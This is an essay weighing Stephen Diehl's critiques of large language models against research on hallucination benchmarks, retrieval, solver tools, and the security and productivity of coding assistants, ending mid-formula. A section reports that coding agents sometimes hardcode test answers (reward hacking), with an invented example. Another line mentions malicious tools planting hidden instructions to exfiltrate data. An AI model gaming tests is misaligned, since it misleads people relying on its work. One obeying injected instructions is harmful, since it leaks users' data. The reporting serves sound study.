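# Stephen Diehl on what large language models can and cannot do

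## Who Stephen Diehl is, and the argument that language models are "word calculators"

Stephen Diehl is a software engineer and essayist who has written since 2023 about building with large language models (LLMs) and about what they can and cannot do. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. In his February 2024 essay *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*, Diehl argued that LLMs handle words the way a pocket calculator handles numbers, quickly and with no comprehension. This is his most general claim about LLMs, because it rests on how they work rather than on testing one.

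Haskell programmers know Diehl for a different work, the guide *What I Wish I Knew When Learning Haskell*. Haskell is a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Newcomers used to find little to read after the beginners' books. In *Sunsetting "What I Wish I Knew"*, Diehl recalled getting hundreds of emails, almost six years after he wrote the first draft, from people who had found the guide invaluable. Oregon State University's *haskell resources* page lists it among the intermediate texts.

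Diehl also campaigned against cryptocurrency. In *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy*, Bayat, Bray and colleagues (2022) told US lawmakers that the technology had an "abject lack of technological utility". Diehl signed the letter, as did the software engineer Grady Booch and the writer Cory Doctorow. Silicon Republic's *Tech experts seek to burst crypto bubble with scathing letter* quoted Diehl on paralysed regulators and spiralling fraud. In *Congressional Letter Campaign*, Diehl described weeks of work on the project, whose organisers had hoped for a few hundred signatures and ended with a list "the length of a phone book".

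Diehl's tutorials show a knowledge of how language models work, which counts against the suspicion that Diehl's doubts about AI are the doubts about crypto applied to a new target. In *GPT-2 in One Function* (April 2023), Diehl wrote out OpenAI's GPT-2, an early LLM, as a single Python function of about 70 lines. Diehl's blog index also lists a November 2024 introduction to fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) and a February 2025 line-by-line reading of FlashAttention, a piece of graphics-chip code that speeds up the most computationally demanding step in these models.

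### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of identical blocks that mix information between positions. It ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The usual design for the blocks is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The numbers that govern the calculation, called parameters, start random. Training adjusts them repeatedly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text.

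Diehl's GPT-2 function takes the tokens, one setting for the blocks, and the parameters as inputs. The 70 lines describe the arithmetic completely, but everything GPT-2 learned from its training text is in the parameters, which are supplied from outside and number between 124 million and 1.5 billion, depending on the version. A programmer can understand every line of such code without knowing what the parameters encode, which matters for any argument based on the model's architecture.

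Scaling means improving models by using more data, computation and parameters, and in *Transformer Architecture* Diehl credits it with much of the recent progress in AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A hallucination is a false statement, or an invented function or source, that a model presents as fact. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, rather than a record of which words go together.

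### The argument of February 2024

The essay is short and rather heated, and its steps do not come in strict order. Put in order, they are roughly these:

1. A machine can get the right answers in a field without understanding it. A calculator does arithmetic with no number theory, and a computer algebra system does calculus faster than a mathematician with no grasp of proof.
2. LLMs match patterns in a huge body of internet text and recombine them in surprising ways.
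3. They have no world model, and their architecture could not develop one.
4. They therefore have no internal conception of truth or falsehood, and cannot tell one from the other.
5. Knowledge is justified true belief. A system that has no machinery for belief, and no concept of truth to justify a belief against, has no knowledge.
6. More parameters will not change any of this, though a fundamentally different architecture might.

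Diehl dismisses the slogan that hallucinations are features and not bugs, since on this account they follow directly from step 4. In the essay, Diehl still credits the models with "enormous genuine utility" and accepts that unlimited coherent text in any style a job calls for may have great economic value, if only because so many office jobs produce text that nobody needs. In *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe* (September 2024), Diehl treats the industry's talk of artificial general intelligence as a staged performance. That is a claim about motives and doesn't settle what the models can do.

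### Understanding is one thing and performance another

Step 1 is true, but it supports the conclusion much less than it appears to. It shows that right answers do not prove understanding, but not that any particular system lacks it. We have other grounds for thinking a calculator lacks understanding, since engineers wrote its rules and anyone can inspect them and see that they contain no number theory. Training, rather than a programmer, produced the rules an LLM follows, and they are stored in its parameters. The argument about LLMs therefore depends entirely on steps 2 and 3.

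If a calculator can beat a mathematician at calculus without comprehending anything, then a lack of comprehension does not by itself limit what a machine can do. Many readers will want to conclude from the essay that LLMs will never write sound software or prove a hard theorem. That conclusion assumes that a machine must comprehend a task to do it well, which the calculator, Diehl's best example, contradicts. The essay is about whether the models are smart, and how well they will perform is a separate question that has to be answered by observation.

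The appeal to justified true belief needs care too. Since Edmund Gettier's counterexamples of 1963, most philosophers have denied that a justified true belief is always knowledge. This does Diehl no harm, because the argument needs only the other half of the definition, that there is no knowledge without belief. What does the work is the assertion that an LLM lacks the machinery for belief, and the essay gives no independent reason for it beyond steps 2 to 4. (Diehl has since used the word "understanding" more freely, remarking in February 2026 that a newer model's errors were not deep failures of understanding, which is a strange comment on a system that has none.)

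Two of the steps can be tested against evidence, however. Step 3 is a claim about what a kind of network can contain. Step 4 is partly a claim about whether a model can tell true from false, an ability it could have to some degree.

### What researchers have found inside the models

Step 3 is a very strong claim as Diehl states it, because a single transformer with a world model would refute the part about architecture. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported one in 2022. They trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello, written as bare sequences of moves, with no rules and no picture of a board. They then trained a second, simple program that could recover the state of the board, square by square, from the network's internal activity. This internal board could have been a by-product with no effect on the network's output, so the researchers altered it in the middle of a game.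 The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position, which showed that it was using the board.

The world is more complex than an Othello board, and a study of planetary orbits favours Diehl. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets, and it became good at predicting where a planet would go next. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force acting on the planet, which ought to be easy for a network that had learned Newton's law of gravity. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law. When the researchers fitted a formula to them, the formula made no physical sense, and it changed with the sample of data. The network seems to have learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits and little else, which can fairly be called "pattern matching".

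So transformers can develop a world model, though a given model may well lack one for a given subject. Finding out requires checking each subject separately, which outsiders mostly cannot do for the largest commercial models.

The evidence on truth and falsehood is more direct. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2, a family of models whose parameters Google publishes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many directions, each of which tends to respond to something a person can name. Some directions responded when a prompt mentioned an athlete or a film about which the model could recall facts, and others responded when it could not. By adjusting these directions, the researchers could make the model decline questions about things it knew or invent details about things it did not know. They had found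 the directions in the base model, before its training as a chat assistant, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version. The distinction had apparently already developed during training on text prediction, and the later training made use of it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how a mechanism of this kind fails. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the internal features that lead to "I don't know" are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. But when the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper he did not write. Their explanation is that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although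 the model could not recall a suitable paper.

The signal tracks whether a name is familiar, which is some way short of a concept of truth. But familiarity goes along with being right often enough to be useful, and a system with such a signal is not "operating in a void", as the essay claims it is.

### How often models guess

A benchmark can measure whether the signal ever reaches the user. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, built one for this purpose. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 factual questions with short answers, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models answer without a search engine or other tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

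One of the sample gradings is for a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, a well-known counterexample to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The sample response combines a claim not to know with the suggestion that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the response still counts as not attempted.

What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

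incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer to the questions it fails to answer correctly. It therefore measures a tendency to guess, and a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's statements are false.

In October 2026 the firm revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and fixing ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the Artificial Analysis methodology page. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

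The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. From these figures one can work out roughly what happens over 1,000 questions:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 45 | 375 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 |

If Argon had no internal sign of which answers were likely to be right and declined questions at random, the questions it answered would be a fair sample of the whole test, and it would get about the same share right if it answered everything. It got about 480 of the 500 questions it answered right, or 96%. The highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scoreboard at the start of November was 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1. It isn't believable that Argon would have beaten that by 28 points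 if it had answered every question. Its refusals fall mostly on questions it would have got wrong, so something in the model separates those from the questions it would get right. Step 4, read as a claim about what LLMs can do, is therefore false of at least this one.

It is harder to say what that something is. Argon may have a signal about its own knowledge, like the one in Gemma 2. Or it may have learned a fact about questions, that obscure-looking ones are usually beyond it. Neither signal would help much against a falsehood that the training text repeats often, because it would look as familiar as a truth. Someone who thinks a "conception of truth" requires understanding what it is for a statement to match the world can accept all these numbers and still agree with Diehl.

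The high rates do not support step 4 either. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses in 59% of the cases where it doesn't give the correct answer, yet it ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it is hardly short of facts. It may lack the signal, or it may have the signal and guess anyway, and the test results don't show which. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model might guess anyway because most benchmarks give credit for a lucky guess but none for an honest refusal, which reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training.

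A more cautious model gets fewer answers right, though. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the older questions, Argon got 50% right and GPT-6 Astra 63%, but their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. Argon's rate was 15% on those questions and 4% on the revised set, so rates from the two versions are not comparable.

On the last step, about parameters, Diehl was right that size alone does not cure hallucination. Among models with published parameters, Jackson and colleagues found that the larger ones knew more facts but did not reliably guess less. But the same results are evidence against the need for a new architecture, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary transformer, was among the models that guessed least. In November 2025 only three of the 36 models on the test had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored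 54 on a harder set of questions. Google may have changed more than the training to get there, but nothing in the figures suggests that it had to abandon the transformer.

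## What Diehl learned from building systems around language models

Companies want LLMs to answer questions about their own contracts, manuals and staff rules, which were not in the models' training data. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model. This should also reduce hallucination, since the model can take its answer from those passages. *The Limitations of RAG* (November 2024), an essay by Diehl, argued that such systems work partly by luck. The essay is mostly jokes and contains no measurements, but it makes specific complaints about parts that an engineer can test and replace.

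### How retrieval works and where it fails

Two days later, in *Tiny GraphRAG (Part 1)*, Diehl gave a plainer account of the method. A program cuts the documents into short passages called chunks, which in Diehl's code are about 200 characters long and overlap a little so that less gets lost at the cuts. An embedding model, a smaller neural network, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors for "I love programming" and "I enjoy writing code" should be close together, although the sentences share only the word "I". The program also converts the user's question into a vector, finds the chunks with the nearest vectors, and puts them into the LLM's input along with the question.

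For the answer to come out right, according to Diehl, five things must all go well:

1. The program cuts the documents in the right places.
2. The embedding model captures what each chunk means.
3. The question's vector lies near the vectors of the chunks that answer it.
4. The search finds those chunks.
5. The LLM combines them coherently and uses nothing else.

The match between a question and its answer can be easy to overlook because they may have no important words in common. For example, an employee who asks "Can I carry over my holiday?" needs the chunk that reads "Unused leave lapses on 31 March".

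Retrieval can also make the opposite mistake and match on surface words, so that a question about Apple's corporate structure returns text about apple pie. Embeddings are meant to prevent this, and a good embedding model would probably handle the Apple question, but company documents are full of product names and abbreviations that weren't in a general model's training data. The LLM may also answer from its own training instead of the retrieved chunks, and can then describe policies that don't exist or that belong to a competitor.

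Diehl's most serious complaint is about sums and averages. If someone asks for the average salary across departments, excluding temporary contractors, Diehl jokes that the system will reply with an essay on the rich tapestry of compensation. A better model would not fix this, even one with flawless arithmetic, because the search returns only a few chunks of text and an average needs every salary. The company should query its payroll database instead.

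Diehl kept working on retrieval with *Tiny GraphRAG*, a 1,000-line version of a Microsoft method that first builds a map of the people, things and relationships in the documents. The map helps when the answer is spread across sections, such as when one covers a drug's chemistry and another covers what happened to the patients. The method doesn't calculate averages either.

### What five imperfect steps add up to

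Diehl compares the whole process to a game of telephone. Parts that look good separately can make a mediocre system. The essay gives no numbers for this, but as an illustration, if five independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 90% per step, the figure is about 59%.

The steps in a real system are not independent. A badly scanned table produces a bad chunk with a misleading vector, which the search misses, so one bad table causes several failures on the same question. If each step works 95% of the time, the system would succeed 95% of the time if all the failures occurred on the same questions, and 75% of the time if no two did. The 77% figure is therefore close to the worst case, and a real system with such steps should do somewhat better.

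Checks and retries matter more. If a check caught every failure and the program retried the failed step once with the same odds, each 95% step would fail only once in 400 times, and the whole sequence would succeed almost 99% of the time. Even with 90% steps, it would succeed 95% of the time. But the check has to be able to detect the failure, and the retry has to be able to produce a different result. RAG is poor at both, because the output doesn't show that the search missed the right passage, and repeating the search with the same vector returns the same chunks.

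Diehl explains why these systems make good demos mostly by motive. He says the projects exist to impress executives, and RAG gives "the appearance of working". But a team could also believe honestly in its demo and still ship a product that nobody can use, because whoever presents a demo picks the questions and has usually tried them beforehand. An employee who puts 20 new questions a day to a system that is right 77% of the time gets four or five wrong answers, as fluent as the others, and has to check all 20 to find them.

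### Where the 95% failure rate comes from

By 2025 Diehl had extended the complaint from RAG to office work in general. In *What is AI actually worth?*, Diehl wrote that text models "are not reliable, consistent, or accurate enough" for the vast majority of knowledge work, and that no breakthrough was in sight to change this. Diehl also cited "some recent studies", without naming them, that put the failure rate of corporate AI projects at about 95%.

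The figure matches one in *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT initiative that develops infrastructure for AI agents. But Diehl's blog index lists the essay under June 17, 2025, and the report didn't come out until July. Diehl may have added the sentence later or taken the number from somewhere else, but no better candidate is known.

Challapally and colleagues asked how far organisations had got with two sorts of AI tool:

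| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% includes every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell. Most of them did not fail, because 80% of all the organisations never piloted a task-specific tool. Rob Wiblin points out in a 2026 critique for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that about a quarter of those that did run a pilot succeeded. Success also required users or executives to see a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved a little time each week would count as a failure.

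The sample was small, with interviews at 52 organisations and 153 survey responses. Five per cent of 52 is two or three organisations. Fortune (2025), whose story made the report's figure famous, gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. Wiblin adds that all four people behind the report work on AI agents, which the report recommends as the solution.

Sean Goedecke, who writes about software engineering, compared the report's 95% failure rate for AI pilots with an 81% rate for ordinary company IT projects and judged the two roughly equal. On the corrected figure of 75%, the AI pilots did slightly better, although the definitions of success differ.

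Other answers in the same report support Diehl more than the headline does. Respondents ranked doubts about output quality as the second most common obstacle, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. For quick tasks such as emails and summaries, 70% preferred AI to a junior colleague, while for complex projects 90% preferred the human. These users roughly share Diehl's judgment. But their opinions date from the first half of 2025 and concern systems that mostly could not remember a correction from one session to the next, so they don't establish what later models do reliably.

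### Letting exact software do the calculation

In *Adventures in Symbolic Algebra with Model Context Protocol* (May 2025), Diehl proposed making LLMs more reliable at mathematics by having the model interpret the request and a computer algebra system do the calculation. Diehl observed that LLMs understood mathematical problems in plain English but were terrible at solving them. Computer algebra systems manipulate formulas exactly but are awkward to use.

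Tool calling makes this possible. The model outputs a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs. Another program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Diehl's shortest example is in the training data he wrote for *Fine-tuning With Tool Calling*. The user wants the roots of x² − 4, the model calls a root-finding function with the coefficients 1, 0 and −4, the function returns −2 and 2, and the model puts them in a sentence. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting models to tools. A tool written to the standard works with any compatible model.

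In the first demonstration, Diehl gave Claude a program for splitting whole numbers into prime factors, arguing that transformers by design cannot do this and have only memorised some examples. The number Diehl chose, 2¹²⁷ − 1, is a famous prime, so its only prime factor is itself. It is one of the few numbers of that size that Claude might have factored just as well from memory.

Diehl's *Symbolic Algebra MCP Server* (2025), the documentation for a project that connects a model to the algebra system SymPy, gives a better example. Water runs into a tank at 0.5 cubic metres a second. It drains into a second tank at 0.3 times the difference between the two water levels, and out of the second tank at 0.3 times that tank's own level. The first tank has a base of 2 square metres and the second a base of 1 square metre, and both tanks start empty. The user wants the levels over time, the levels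 they settle at, and a check that the two results agree.

The model first turns the English into equations for the levels h₁ and h₂:

2 · dh₁/dt = 0.5 − 0.3(h₁ − h₂)

dh₂/dt = 0.3(h₁ − h₂) − 0.3h₂

It passes these to SymPy through a series of calls that declare the variables, store the equations and solve them for the levels over time. Then it sets both rates of change to zero and calls a different solver to find the final levels, which are 3.33 and 1.67 metres. The solution over time should approach the same values, and if it doesn't, there was an error in the solving.

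The check doesn't catch mistakes in the equations that the model wrote, because both routes start from them. If the model had misread the problem and made the flow between the tanks depend on h₁ alone, both routes would put the first tank at 1.67 metres, half the true level, and the check would pass.

*Interfacing MCP with Combinatorial, Convex, and SMT Solvers* (June 2025) connects language models to programs that find schedules, layouts and designs meeting a list of constraints. Diehl admits that nothing guarantees the model reads the problem correctly, so he wants a human to check the solutions, above all where safety is at stake. One example in the post asks for the "optimal" diameter of a water pipe, given a flow rate, a maximum pressure drop and the formulas that connect them. By those formulas, any diameter from about 15 to 36 centimetres is acceptable, but the request doesn't specify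 what to optimise. A narrow pipe is cheaper to buy and a wide one is cheaper to pump through, so the solver's answer depends on how the model states the problem.

Diehl's posts give examples but no success rate, and the project, USolver, is now archived. According to Glama's *USolver* page, Diehl stopped work on it after moving to the company OneChronos. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, measured the success rate of a very similar system. In *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* (2025), Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4 twenty problems in English, including timetables and logic puzzles, and ran each five times. Szeider inspected all 100 answers and found them correct.

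The design accounts for much of this. The software checks each line the model adds and returns a precise error if the line is faulty, and the model compares the solution with the original problem before accepting it. One puzzle, about placing points on a grid with no three in a line, took more than seven solving attempts on average. Checking and retrying improve the system's odds of success, and coding assistants benefit in the same way when a language server reports their errors. However, the test set had only twenty problems, and Szeider claims success only for small and medium-sized problems. In informal trials of four other models, only GPT-4.1 did comparably well.

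Diehl found that a setup with tools could work five times in a row and fail on the sixth for no visible reason. In *Remote MCP Servers* (May 2025), Diehl also warned that a malicious tool could return hidden instructions for the model to send private data to an attacker.

### Searching for programs instead of predicting them

*Program Synthesis: The λ in the Machine* (June 2025) takes the idea further. Diehl wants software that searches for a program that provably meets a specification, whereas a model that predicts code piece by piece produces something that looks like a correct program. In his example, the programmer writes most of a function for joining two lists and leaves a gap. The language tracks the lengths of lists, so it can compute how long the missing part must be, and a search program tries combinations of the available pieces until one fits.

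The result is only as good as the specification. A function that filled the gap with copies of a single item would also have the right length. Someone has to write a specification that rules this out, and do the same for every library the program uses, while an LLM can learn from ordinary undocumented code. Diehl concedes that token prediction will therefore dominate for the foreseeable future. He compares the dream of provably correct programs to the elegant languages that lost to C and Java.

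### Whether the models of 2026 still need tools

*Making AI smarter with AI*, a July 2026 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, suggests that the reasons for using tools have changed. Claude Fable 5 wrote the post, and the mathematician Andrej Bauer edited it. It describes a database of mathematical facts that a model can search through MCP. Claude Fable 5 also wrote the software on its own, and Bauer reviewed it after each phase without needing to intervene, which is far more than Diehl credited models with in 2025.

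Even so, the post calls LLMs unreliable about all the mathematics they know. While testing the database, Claude Fable 5 claimed that some network of at most eight points has a certain kind of symmetry. The database returned no examples, because the smallest such network has nine points. This is one anecdote, and Bauer's group was still measuring how much the database helps in practice. But here the tool exposed a confident error by supplying a fact, rather than by doing algebra that the model can't do.

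Diehl had already found a reason for using tools that doesn't depend on the model being bad at mathematics. In the May post, he said that the design of transformers prevents them from doing such computation. In the June post, he allowed that a model reasoning at length might solve a Sudoku by trial and error, but objected mainly to the waste, since a dedicated solver finishes almost instantly.

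## What Diehl reports from using coding assistants, and what productivity studies found

A coding assistant is a model connected to a codebase so that it can read, edit and test code. Programming suits the design in which exact software checks a model's work, because programmers already have compilers and tests. In *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem* (August 2025), Diehl judged several assistants based on his own use. He gives no counts or timings, and his verdicts apply to the models available that month.

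### One engineer's ranking

Diehl found Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro astonishing at analysis. It could read hundreds of thousands of lines of code and find a single typo, but when asked for a simple search-and-replace, it repeatedly tried and failed to edit the file. This may be because assistants often edit files through tool calls that must quote the old text exactly, and a model can understand code but still misquote it.

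Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and the cheaper Sonnet 4 were brilliant less often, but they followed instructions and restructured code precisely. Diehl advised using Claude for routine work and Gemini for analysis. Diehl called OpenAI's GPT-5 "next to useless" for anything beyond trivial scripts. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, so Diehl had used it for less than four weeks, and probably for only a few days. That was enough time to find its faults but not to learn how to work around them, as Diehl had clearly done with Claude and Gemini.

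### What the surrounding tools can catch

Diehl considers the ordinary ChatGPT website useless for serious programming, because the model sees only what the user pastes in and is "coding blindfolded". He wants an assistant that can search the codebase and use a language server, a program that reports errors, types and definitions in code. He also recommends linters, which flag suspicious code, and strongly typed languages, whose compilers reject operations on the wrong kind of value.

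Diehl complains that models invent functions. Suppose a model writes a call to `customer.orders_by_year(2025)`, a function that doesn't exist in the codebase. Without tools, the mistake may go unnoticed until the program runs that line. A language server can report it immediately, and the model can then look up the real function and correct the call.

Another complaint is that models put placeholders or oversimplified logic in critical places without warning. The same tools are nearly useless here. A function that should check a password but always returns "true" has the right type, so a language server won't flag it. To catch the error, someone has to read the code or write a test that tries a wrong password.

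In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits describes a mistake by Claude that only tests caught. Claude attributed a crash in a plagiarism detector to a function that calls itself, and rewrote the function. The crash disappeared, but the detector now found nothing and its tests failed. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which Macs treat as the same name by default. Claude's explanation was plausible enough that the engineer, who had written the original function, at first thought it might be right.

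### Passing the test without fixing the fault

Tests help only if the model tries to fix the code, and Diehl found that models often didn't. Asked to repair a failing test, they would write code that produced the expected answer for that test and nothing else. An invented example:

```
# Failing test: shipping_cost(12, "France") should equal 18.50

function shipping_cost(weight, country):
    if weight == 12 and country == "France":
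        return 18.50                  # passes the test
    return weight * old_rate(country)  # still wrong
```

Every other parcel still gets the wrong price, but the test now passes, so the fault is harder to notice than before.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this visible-test overfitting and distinguishes it from tampering with the tests, for example by weakening a check or marking a test to be skipped. Diehl attributes the behaviour to models' ignorance of good engineering practice. Training is a more likely cause. AI companies reward models for passing tests, and a special case like the one above earns the reward, which is why researchers call the behaviour reward hacking.

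How often agents cheat seems to depend heavily on how clear the task is. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents hardcoded test answers on 0% to 2.1% of the clearly stated problems, but on 22% to 44% of the ambiguous ones. The percentages for ambiguous problems are all ninths, so there may have been very few of these problems. The results support Diehl's advice to write precise prompts and never just "make it work". Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less, though the researchers could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks.

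*SpecBench* (2026) gives some reason to think it had. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents can see tests that check each feature separately, and the researchers then run hidden tests that use several features together. The agents passed the visible tests at a uniform rate, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew with task complexity. Cheating explains only part of that gap, because while some agents had stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table, as Diehl would have predicted, others had written real features that failed to work together, which human programmers also do.

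### How much of the code is insecure

Diehl wrote that a "recent study" had found security flaws in 45% of AI-generated code. The figure is from Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing such flaws and announced the figure on July 30, 2025 in *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks*. According to the full *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 short functions, each with a piece missing and a comment describing what it should do. The functions covered four programming languages and four well-known weaknesses, with five functions for each combination.

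One task asked for a database query that looks up a user by a typed-in ID. If the model pastes the typed text straight into the query, an attacker can type a command instead of an ID. A safe version passes the ID separately, so the database never treats it as a command. The instructions did not mention security. Veracode's own scanner found that in 45% of cases, the model had not chosen the safe version.

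Every task could be done insecurely, so the 45% failure rate does not describe AI-generated code in general, most of which doesn't involve database queries or passwords. Models failed 86% of the tasks on cross-site scripting (letting an attacker's code into a web page) and 88% of those on log injection (letting an attacker forge log entries), so to average 45% they must have done far better on the other two weaknesses. Veracode tested the models on filling in a single function, without the tools that Diehl insists on.

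When Veracode repeated the test in October 2025, GPT-5, which Diehl had dismissed, wrote secure code in 70% of the tasks. The models he recommended, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, did so in 59% and 49%. That doesn't make GPT-5 the better assistant, but a few days of use would hardly reveal this difference in security.

There has been little progress since. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* puts the average pass rate at 56% and the best new model, GPT-5.5, at 68%, below the 72% that GPT-5 Mini scored the year before. Diehl attributes the flaws to models taking shortcuts to save tokens. Reasoning models, which spend more tokens before answering, scored higher in 2026, at 56% against 51% for the others, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. That difference is too small for shortcuts to be the only cause.

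Tests of complete assistants give worse results than Veracode's. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the working code written by the agents it tested had flaws an attacker could exploit. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues took 150 vulnerabilities from real software and had six agents rewrite the affected code as a function, as a whole file and as a larger part of the project. The specification again left out security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded.

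Depending on the agent, 74% to 91% of the solutions worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure in only 25% of the tasks. These figures imply that at least 65% of each agent's working solutions were open to attack, close to the 2025 result.

Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, so models should do better on everyday code. The original developers had also made each of these mistakes, presumably without AI, and neither benchmark measures how often a good engineer would avoid them given the same instructions. Diehl's claim that a junior engineer would know better is therefore untested. But his worry about managers who accept a model's output because it runs is well founded, since the fact that code ran on these tasks was very weak evidence that it was safe.

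### Whether assistants save time

In another essay, *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, Diehl calls the models a "legitimate, if incremental, step forward in developer productivity". He used them for routine code, for ideas on tricky problems and for rewording documentation.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which found a loss in productivity. It was a randomized trial run at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

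The tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The setting was hard for an assistant because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines and had strict standards, and the programmers knew them far better than any model could. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say the result may not hold for other work or later models. But the study also found that experienced engineers misjudged the effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, and that finding does carry over. Diehl's description of the effect as "incremental" is also an experienced engineer's impression, as is every enthusiast's claim of a tenfold gain.

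METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and by 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include no effect (from 38% faster to 9% slower, and from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these estimates unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also reduced participation. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The missing tasks are mostly those where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger.

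Self-reported gains are much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap between speed and value makes sense, since people use AI to build things that would not otherwise have been worth the time. METR still doubts that the gains are this large. Its own staff, who know the earlier trial well, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more, and METR judged the claims exaggerated in both cases where it could examine the resulting work.

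### From written code to shipped software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, and measured output at six stages. Lines of code go into files, and developers save related changes together as a commit. A pull request asks colleagues to review changes and merge them into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users. These are the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

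| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work unattended added further commits. With all three kinds of tool together, commits rose by about 180% and releases by about 30%.

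The explanation Demirer and colleagues propose is that each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. Their model of this is simple enough to try out. If the output of one stage grows by a factor G while the human work at the next stage stays the same, then with the values they fitted to the autocomplete data, the next stage grows by

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

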